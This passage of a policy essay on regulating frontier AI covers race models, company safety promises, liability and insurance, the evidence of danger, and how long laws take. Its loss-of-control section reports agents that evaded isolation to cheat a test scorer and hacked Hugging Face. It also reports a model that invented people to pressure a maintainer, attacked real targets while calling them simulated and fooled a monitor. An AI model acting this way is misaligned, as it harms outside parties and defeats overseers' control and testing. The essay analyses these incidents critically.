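| 5 teams, skill matters less | 80% | 83% |
| 2 teams, skill matters more | 0% | 23% |
| 5 teams, skill matters more | 20% | 45% |

Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know how close their rivals are. A team without this knowledge chooses a moderate level of safety, but a team that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead.

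The numbers depend heavily on enmity. Full enmity means that a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, which is hard to believe of most executives. If enmity (*e*) is 0.5, the 50% in the first row falls to zero and the 67% to 42%. The model also has a single race with one prize, whereas real developers have released dozens of AI models and overtaken each other repeatedly. The race model fits best if someone is about to build a system that permanently settles the contest, which some of these companies' leaders seem to expect.

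The model also explains why a developer might ask for a rule it would not follow if its rivals didn't. If a law forced every team to choose full safety, the most capable team would still win, the disaster would not happen, and no team would be worse off.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tried to measure how much of the problem comes from racing and how much from the externality. In the model, three developers choose how much of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that beats top human experts in every field. A catastrophe at any one developer destroys the stakes of all three, but each counts only its own expected loss from the hazard it adds. The first developer to reach the later stage has the best odds of winning a large commercial prize.

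When the three developers race, they get through the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that serves their joint interests, they take 69 months and the chance is about 4%. Removing the contest for the prize first, while leaving the externality in place, closes more than 90% of the gap. If only one developer holds back, its rivals slow down only partway, and risk falls much less than under a rule for all three.

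These figures are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose how strongly the prize attracts developers so that they would race that fast. So the model shows what follows if developers are racing, not whether they are. If full-speed development carries a 25% risk, removing the contest first closes 69% of the gap. Below a risk of about 12%, no contest, however strong, reproduces the assumed speed.

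The two models treat openness differently because they involve different kinds of information. In Gan's model, developers slow to the coordinated pace if they all publish their findings about capability at once, because nobody then has a lead to defend. In *Racing to the Precipice*, knowledge of rivals adds danger, because a developer that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry. Real companies, however, publish late and withhold a good deal, and anything they publish also reaches foreign competitors.

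### What outsiders cannot see

A developer knows how its model did in testing, what staff worried about and how often something nearly went wrong, but buyers mostly see a price and a product that works. If one company spends an extra $500 million on safety and another only claims to, customers can hardly tell them apart, so the careful company cannot charge more to recover the money.

A developer's rivals also cannot check what it is doing. Two developers may both prefer to slow down, but neither has much reason to believe the other's promise to do so.

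Outsiders may learn very little even from a frank disclosure. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Anthropic warned investors in its leaked share prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An investor can't tell from that warning whether the next model is safe to release. Basu also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, people inside the company knew something that regulators and customers needed to know but for months had no way of finding out.

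Developers can also misjudge risk in good faith. Suppose five companies have similar models, and some overestimate the risk while others underestimate it. The first to release will probably be the one that most underestimated the danger, even if the five are right on average. Trout expects such errors to be common in a young industry with many venture-backed startups and confident founders. Companies also have a weaker incentive to do safety research because they pay for it while their rivals get much of the benefit for free.

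### How companies kept earlier promises

If reputation were enough to close these gaps, companies should have kept their public promises well. Researchers have checked two sets of them.

Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies made eight commitments to the White House, including testing models before release and protecting their weights from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) turned the commitments into a detailed rubric and scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The average for protecting weights was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero.

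A zero here means that the company published nothing that earned a point. It may have had excellent security and kept the details private, which is sensible up to a point because thieves could use them. But then the public can't check whether the company kept its promise, and allowing that check is much of the reason to make a promise public.

In Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks defining which risks were intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. Stelling, Murray and colleagues, in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored only 52%. Hardly any company put a number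 on the risk it would tolerate or named a capability that would make it pause development.

The low scores show how little a company can write and still say that it has a framework. They are not evidence that the companies broke their word, since nobody in Seoul had promised to meet 65 criteria.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict AI rules, has independent experts grade AI companies in its *AI Safety Index*. In the December 2025 edition, they judged eight companies on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or D-minus. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of far more capable systems. The institute's politics may have biased the grades, but that less easily explains the differences between companies. Voluntary promises seem to work tolerably with the companies that care most about their reputation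 for safety, and much less well with the others.

### The White House Accord

The latest promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The title covers more than it seems to, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that companies should set up:

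1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should also stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
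4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

On paper this goes further than California's law, which requires no outside audit. But the Accord creates no legal requirement and sets no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Basu reports that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, called the Accord "in many ways a positive step" but said it left questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

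The third layer matters most for the problem of hidden knowledge, but it has an obvious weakness. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) criticized a similar plan of Amodei's, under which outside evaluators would work inside each company with nearly the same access as employees. Amodei had compared them to bank supervisors. Karpf replied that supervisors sit in banks because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He argued that evaluators without that backing would earn far less than the engineers beside them and end up applying for jobs at the company. He compared them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron's collapse. The comparison may be too harsh on people whose careers depend on a reputation for independence, but a company can send voluntary evaluators home, which a bank cannot do with its supervisors.

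The Accord also leaves each company free to develop AI as fast as it likes, so in Gan's model it does not slow the race. Its audits could still lower the risk by improving safety work.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to set up a safety standards body by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The model is FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. FINRA is an odd precedent for self-regulation because the law requires brokers who deal with the public to join it, and a federal agency supervises it. Without those two features, a developer that disliked a standard could leave.

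### Reputation and recruitment

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives the best account of how a company might make its rivals safer without any law. Amodei calls this process a "Race to the Top". Anthropic adopts some responsible practice, and engineers who care about it join for that reason. Amodei asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Sometimes customers and the press have the same effect.

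This is plausible, because good researchers are scarce and companies compete hard for them. September's events offer some support. By Karpf's account, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's plan for slowing down. But the evidence for the recruitment effect is mostly Amodei's recollection. Companies can also attract recruits only with practices that recruits can see, and rivals are most likely to copy a practice when adopting it would hurt them less than losing engineers. Delaying a flagship model for six months is a much larger sacrifice. Amodei himself calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real", and in the same essay he proposes legislation on testing, audits and the pace of development.

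Employees do not always push for caution. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it, staff revolted and investors pressed for his return. He was back within four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Anthropic has tried to build a sturdier governance structure. It listed its shares on 19 November 2026 with an independent trust that can appoint most of the directors, while its founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. No one has yet seen what the trust would do if safety required a very expensive decision.

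### Lawsuits and insurance

Liability law could in principle correct the externality by itself, but only if the company can pay for the damage. Trout, who works for a firm that insures AI risks, considered whether developers could pay a $20 billion court judgment, roughly the most he thinks commercial insurers could cover for one company. Contrary to his expectation, he found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could have paid, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Many startups could not have, and he was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic.

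His figures date from 2025, when investors valued Anthropic at about $60 billion and OpenAI at $300 billion. By September 2026, OpenAI was reportedly raising money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and Anthropic's prospectus described a path to more than $2 trillion. Both companies now look able to survive a $20 billion judgment, although their valuations are not cash they could use to pay it.

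For damage on that scale, then, the cap in the worked example barely matters, so if large developers are still too careless, there must be another cause. Trout mainly blames the race for market share, the neglect of safety research and overconfidence. He doubts that Altman or Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for an accident. But the $20 billion limit is set by what insurers can cover. A disaster like covid-19 would cost eight hundred times as much, and no developer could pay for it.

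Insurance could also help, because an insurer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to inspect its customer, charge more for unsafe practices and refuse cover to a company that will not change them. Like the verifiers in the FRONTIER Act, the insurer would have to estimate a risk that nobody can measure well, but it would lose its own money if its estimate was too low. However, an insured company has less to fear from an accident, a problem known as moral hazard. Insurers have also sometimes charged too little to win business, or accepted token compliance from customers. Insurance therefore makes the public safer only if the insurer's inspections reduce risk by more than the cover increases it.

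Insurance currently has little effect on catastrophic risk. Existing policies cap what the insurer pays on each claim, and Trout is almost certain that they exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure. He wants the law to require a few major developers to buy insurance that covers only catastrophes, preferably from a single specialised insurer that they own together, and to forbid them to insure themselves through subsidiaries. Developers who shared an insurer would all pay for one member's accident, so each would want the others inspected. He does not expect such an insurer to appear unless the law requires developers to buy this insurance.

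## How much danger has been shown, and how much proof a law needs

Developers can take too much risk only if their models pose a serious danger. Many people who want to postpone strict rules accept that developers have poor incentives, but think the dangers are still too uncertain to target with a law. The evidence varies a lot between the four dangers the proposals list. The events of 2026 revealed a good deal about cyberattacks and loss of control, but much less about biological weapons and automated AI research.

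### Cyberattack

Hackers already use AI models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Anthropic's Claude model to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments commissioned after their 2023 summit, found more evidence of AI use in real attacks than there had been a year earlier. Much of that evidence came from AI companies' own analyses.

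Anthropic announced a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. Instead, it set up a programme with companies such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase to secure important software (Anthropic, 2026). Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explained in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that what had worried Anthropic most in its internal tests was the model's ability to turn software flaws into working attacks and link those into a complete break-in. According to Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, the model could reportedly do this with unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and unauthorised users had reportedly gained access to it within weeks.

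The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the British government, tested the model independently. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it thought would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

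The simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The model also failed to complete a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but AISI could not say how it would do against good defences. The best-documented real attacks have done far less than the $1 billion of damage that counts as catastrophic under California law, so a catastrophic AI cyberattack is still a prediction.

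### Biological weapons

No publicly known biological attack has involved help from an AI model, so the evidence comes from experiments. The most realistic is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a real laboratory working through tasks resembling the construction of a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

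Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without, which was not a significant difference. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. People with models got further through the intermediate steps, and when the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that a model made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean that models made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

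So few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a large effect. It would have needed roughly 250 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling of such a low success rate. The models it tested are also now well over a year old.

Novices do much better on computer-based biology tasks when they can use models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On a test of practical virology questions, their average score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. These gains don't show that novices could do the work in a laboratory, because a correct answer about a procedure doesn't give anyone steady hands or the experience to notice that a cell culture is dying. Nobody has published a comparable laboratory trial of the models of late 2026, and the gap between knowing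 a procedure and carrying it out may have narrowed.

Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. That was a sensible precaution, but those results are weaker evidence of danger than tests showing that the models would help.

### Loss of control

The largest incident of 2026 began in a test of hacking ability. In July, OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents, each a copy of a model working on its own, try to break into practice software and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other and from the internet. Some tasks were accidentally impossible.

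Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents stuck on impossible tasks then found an unapproved way to exchange messages. About 1,200 of them sent more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to cheat on the test, and some ended their own runs early to gather information for the others. About 700 went on to join an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test would be scored.

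According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained some private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. None of this improved their scores, because OpenAI's scoring did not include the check they were trying to bypass.

OpenAI was slow to notice the agents' activity. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not realize this was happening. A security alert led OpenAI to the activity on 19 July, eight days after the agents broke into Hugging Face and three days after Hugging Face publicly reported an intrusion.

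The independent evidence about this incident is good but narrow. Two of the investigators came from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and read about 1,300 transcripts, mostly with the help of AI models, which they said were often unreliable. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. It chose the dates they could examine, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also noted, and it could remove non-public information from their report. On the forum LessWrong, readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* complained that the team could not run experiments on the main model involved, and some denied that the inquiry was independent at all. That denial goes too far, since the published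 findings are unflattering to OpenAI. But the investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response, which a regulator would most want to know about.

UK AISI had its own incident later in July. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unapproved actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond its task in 9 of its 43 runs, about one in five.

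Anthropic found four more cases in its own records, all from hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Another model, Opus 4.7, attacked a real company that shared a name with the test's fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. A search of some 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

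It matters whether the models treated these targets as real. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's researchers reran parts of the incident with increasingly clear signs that the internet was real, and the model carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) reported similar results from simulated versions of the AISI test. The model often gave invalid reasons for treating people as simulated, and it often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar results. At least for Mythos 5, then, the belief that it was in a test is a poor excuse for the attacks.

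Newer models do better. In Anthropic's replication of one of these situations, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two later models.

These incidents are serious, but they fall well short of the loss of control that people fear most, in which a system permanently escapes its developer and pursues its own aims. Anthropic found no sign in its own incidents of goals beyond the assigned task. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the OpenAI investigation, wrote that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, as opposed to the automatic scorer. The catastrophic version is a prediction about what would happen if a more capable system behaved similarly. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm of agents might take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions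 of dollars of damage, but he offered no calculation for either the date or the sum.

### Automated AI research

The evidence for automated AI research comes almost entirely from the companies. In the same essay, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. He said this was starting to happen across the industry.

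An outsider can see that progress has been fast but not why. Anthropic spends far more on computing than it did in 2023, and more chips would speed up progress even if humans did all the research. People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In 2025 Joel Becker and colleagues at METR had experienced programmers do some tasks with AI tools and some without. The programmers thought the tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. The tools have improved greatly since then and almost certainly save time now, but the companies' impressions don't reliably show how much.

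Because automated research would do its harm by hastening the other dangers, any disaster it caused would look like a cyberattack or a pandemic.

### The case for reading the evidence sceptically

Nobody died in any of these incidents, and Amodei himself calls the economic damage from the OpenAI incident minimal. A sceptic can fairly say that, after years of warnings, the best examples of danger are some stolen data, deleted records and a rejected piece of code.

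The conditions were also unusual. The testers had told the models to hack and switched off safeguards that the public versions have. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. The programmer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents in this position attacked real targets. AISI agreed that its design choices had partly enabled the behaviour and said it could not tell how likely the behaviour was elsewhere. Anthropic thinks it is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to carry out a cyberattack.

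This is a good reason for ordinary customers not to worry much, but it is a weaker objection to rules for developers, who routinely run their most capable models without the usual safeguards. The incidents happened in those runs. Thieves who stole a model's weights could also run it without the company's external filters, as can anyone who downloads an open-weight model.

Sceptics also point out that the companies advertise the power of the models they describe as dangerous, and that calling a model too dangerous to release makes it sound very good. The Anthropic document that reported safety tests of Mythos Preview also announced "a striking leap" in the model's benchmark scores, some seven months before Anthropic sold shares to the public. AISI's results largely dispel the suspicion of exaggeration for hacking ability, but there is no such outside check for automated research.

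Self-reporting can also understate danger. In July Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude attacked real targets because it thought they were part of the exercise. After a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew that explanation, which had been too favorable to Claude.

The fullest sceptical account of AI risk is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the economy because organisations had to restructure to use them. They expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes have serious consequences. They argue that a capability shown in a laboratory gives an AI system power over the world only if people grant it access and authority, which they can refuse to do. They regard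 catastrophic loss of control as speculative and would rather make society resilient, for instance through better computer security, than restrict who can build powerful models. In a guide to the essay that September, they added that "normal" did not mean mundane or predictable.

The incidents of 2026 support part of this view, since they suggest that ordinary precautions can prevent much of the harm. A careful human stopped the worst attack in AISI's test, and Anthropic believes that properly isolated test environments would have prevented its incidents. But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also relies on organisations being cautious with powerful systems when mistakes could do serious harm, and the leading developers and a government safety institute all gave hacking agents more access than they could supervise. AISI admitted that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several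 cases.

Kapoor helped write the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and Narayanan was a senior adviser to it. People can therefore agree on much of the evidence and still disagree about what governments should do.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. Bengio and colleagues deliberately recommend no policy in their review.

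It does report that testing a model reliably before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A government that waits two years for better evidence may find that the tests have become less trustworthy in the meantime. That risk would still have to be weighed against what the government might learn by waiting.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue against demanding strong proof, though not against using evidence. They say the existing evidence is lopsided because companies hold much of it and choose what to disclose, and because researchers study familiar, easily measured harms more than new or diffuse ones. A high standard of proof therefore systematically neglects some risks, however large they are. They add that tobacco and fossil fuel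 companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation.

They propose starting with rules that produce evidence. Their 15 goals for regulation include a register of models, independent risk assessments and incident reporting. Events in the summer of 2026 illustrate why these might be needed. Platformer pointed out that OpenAI was not required to publish its account in such detail. A more secretive company could have said much less, and the public record on loss of control would look far more reassuring. METR has since urged companies to log such incidents systematically and open the most serious to deeper investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

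*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) similarly concluded that evidence for policy should include modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and historical comparison as well as observed harm. Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned this expert review in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. It recommended transparency and a system for reporting incidents, without endorsing any particular bill. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of what AI researchers around the world agree on, also recommends that policymakers set up reporting by frontier developers to generate evidence.

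Others want a problem to be demonstrated before a law is passed. Martin Casado, of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, has argued that AI rules should address marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems, and that advocates of new rules have not shown what that added danger is. His firm invests heavily in AI companies, but the argument still deserves an answer. If a frightening prediction is enough to justify a law, it can justify almost any law. Legislators can also learn from real failures where things go wrong. Anthropic admits that its checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe, because it had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no legitimate solution. A legislature writing mandatory tests in 2025 is unlikely to have thought of such an exercise either.

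Casper and his co-authors have a good reply for laws that require disclosure and incident reports, which burden developers little and are useful even if the danger turns out to be small. Their argument is much weaker for a power to block releases. Blocking a model produces little evidence about what it would have done, so the case for that power has to rest on the danger itself.

Requiring demonstrated harm before passing a law works worst for biological weapons, because a single convincing demonstration could be a pandemic. Anyone who wants proof before then would have to accept evidence short of actual harm, such as a laboratory trial in which novices clearly do better with a model than without one.

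### Which dangers meet which standard

"Proof" can mean anything from a plausible argument to a disaster that has already happened. The table compares the evidence as of December 2026 against four standards of proof.

| Danger | A catastrophe has happened | Smaller harm has happened | Outside tests or investigations show the ability or conduct | There is a plausible route to catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
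| Cyberattack | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biological weapons | No | No | On computer tasks, but not in the laboratory | Yes |
| Loss of control | No | Yes, from agents in tests | Yes | Yes |
| Automated AI research | No | No | No | Yes, by speeding up the others |

The evidence for cyberattack and loss of control now meets every standard of proof short of an actual catastrophe. It was much weaker in 2024, when Dean Ball argued for waiting. Anyone who asked then for real incidents and independent tests now has both, and would need a new reason to treat these two dangers as hypothetical.

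The evidence on biological weapons fully meets only the weakest standard. A legislator might still act on them first, without stronger proof, because the possible death toll is so large. A new trial with current models could quickly strengthen or weaken the evidence. For automated research, the companies hold most of the missing evidence, and requiring them to report how much of their research AI carries out would provide some of it with little effort.

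Just Security drew a stronger conclusion from Mythos Preview, which was that regulators should be able to test models before release and withhold those that pose unacceptable risks. It argued that no authority could have stopped Anthropic if it had decided to release the model widely. This is a fair point about hacking ability, which AISI can measure reasonably well. It is harder to apply to loss of control, where a regulator relying on the developer's tests would have seen no reason to withhold Mythos 5. Anthropic also found that one of its new monitoring systems would have missed that model's incident because the monitor accepted the model's claims about being in a simulation. Properly isolating test environments would have worked without anyone judging the model's intentions, and a law could require that now.

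## How delay could leave a danger unaddressed

Waiting for clear evidence of a danger is safe only if the warning time (*W*), between that evidence and serious harm, is longer than the response time (*R*), between that evidence and an enforceable rule.

The delay argument has four steps:

1. Governments take years to turn evidence into a working rule.
2. AI can get from the first clear evidence of a danger to serious harm in less time than that.
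3. Nobody can undo some of what happens in between, so a late rule cannot simply catch up.
4. Emergency measures are a poor substitute for a rule.

### How long a law takes

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act came into force in August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models applied a year later, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until 2 August 2026, 63 months after the proposal. The last year of delay was deliberate. The Commission says that its AI Office used the time to collect information and hold technical talks with developers, and that the office still prefers such talks to its other tools.

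Other parts of the Act will take effect even later, because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products to August 2028. One reason, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, was to give companies the necessary technical standards and guidelines before the duties began. These rules are not aimed at frontier developers, but strict rules for those developers would face the same problem, because a law that requires a test cannot work until someone has written the test.

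An enforcer also needs staff. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the AI Office had 145 people, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission wants 38 more staff, if the 2027 budget allows. Christoph (2026) cites a recommendation in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* of at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

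Christoph's closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, whose duties for the largest online platforms began in August 2023. The Commission opened cases within months but didn't issue its first fine, against X, until December 2025. At that pace, the first fine under the AI Act would come around the end of 2028, more than seven years after the Commission proposed the Act.

California has been much faster. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 and, after the governor vetoed it, introduced SB 53 in January 2025. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, about 12 months after its introduction and 23 months after SB 1047's. This was partly because SB 53 leaves out the slowest components. It doesn't require specific tests or an auditor, so the state didn't have to write standards or license anyone. Illinois's law requires an audit, but only from 2028. Stricter rules seem to take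 longer, which makes delay a bigger problem for them than for transparency laws.

The European figure of 63 months is somewhat unfair, because the 2021 proposal had almost nothing in it about general-purpose models. Legislators added duties for the models behind products like ChatGPT after its release in November 2022, while the bill was still under negotiation. The time from that release to enforcement was 44 months. This history also supports the other side of the dispute, because if the EU had passed the original text promptly, its AI law would have had hardly any rules for frontier developers.

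AI improved a great deal over the same period. The programming scores below come from Anthropic's October 2024 post *The case for targeted regulation*, and the hacking results come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

| Date | Law | AI at about the same time |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act | GPT-3, the best-known model, writes short passages of plausible text |
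| October 2023 | The EU is still negotiating | Claude 2 solves 2% of the problems in a test of real programming work |
| October 2024 | The AI Act has been in force for two months; California's governor has just vetoed SB 1047 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet solves 49% |
| April 2025 | SB 53 is before California's legislature | Models begin to complete expert-level hacking exercises |
| April 2026 | SB 53 has been in force for three months; the EU cannot yet enforce its duties | Mythos Preview succeeds at 73% of them |

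The jump from 2% to 49% slightly overstates the models' progress, because the later score comes from a version of the test with the faulty problems removed. But scores rose on other tests too. On a set of very hard science questions, the best score went from 39% to 77% in ten months, close to the 81% that human experts achieved.

Test scores measure ability, though, not the harm that *W* depends on. For hacking, one can at least estimate how quickly the ability spreads. Mythos Preview provided clear evidence of that ability on 7 April 2026. If open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in hacking, as Epoch AI estimated in October, anyone could download a roughly comparable model by October or November 2026. A law begun in April would take effect in April 2027 at California's pace, or in December 2029 at the pace of the EU's rules for general-purpose models, counted from ChatGPT's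 release.

The ability would therefore spread before either law arrived, but the harm might not. By late May, companies using Mythos had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software within a month, and a scan of over 1,000 open-source projects had found 6,202 more, according to InfoQ (2026). Programmers still have to fix these flaws, but each one they fix is useless to an attacker with a similar model six months later. For hacking, *W* is therefore probably longer than seven months, though nobody knows by how much.

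### What becomes hard to undo

Delay matters partly because a late rule often can't put things back as they were. David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can easily change it but can't foresee its effects. By the time they know the effects, the technology is so much a part of the economy that changing it is slow and expensive. This is now called the Collingridge dilemma. One of his examples was a British royal commission in the early days of the motor car, which thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

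Because early regulators would be guessing, Collingridge wanted governments to prefer choices they could easily correct if the guess was wrong, rather than regulate everything early. For frontier AI, it therefore matters which changes are hard to correct. The evidence for the four main candidates differs a lot.

The best-documented case is the release of a model's weights. When the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a leading model in January 2025, people around the world copied them, and no government could withdraw every copy. A leak has the same effect, as happened with Meta's LLaMA. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but thinks export controls can still help at the right chokepoints. Such controls might limit what people can do with a published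 model, but the model remains available.

Even if a rule about release arrived on time, it could be useless if the model were stolen before release. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* therefore proposes that governments decide in advance which systems are too risky to build. Governments would then have to predict a model's dangers before training, which is much harder than testing a finished model.

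Delay could also let people come to depend on deployed systems, though this danger is closer to conjecture. If hospitals and banks had relied on a model for years, a regulator would hesitate to switch it off. The only real test so far is weak evidence against this. In June 2026 the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw a model that the company said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and customers went back to older models. But the withdrawn model was three days old, so few customers can have built much around it.

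There is some evidence that the industry's political power is growing. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in commitments, to oppose candidates who favour strict AI laws. Anthropic has funded the other side, giving $20 million to a rival group in February 2026, and in June Amodei promised substantial money for the company's own legislative proposals. Amodei also worries that AI companies could capture the state, as the East India Company once did.

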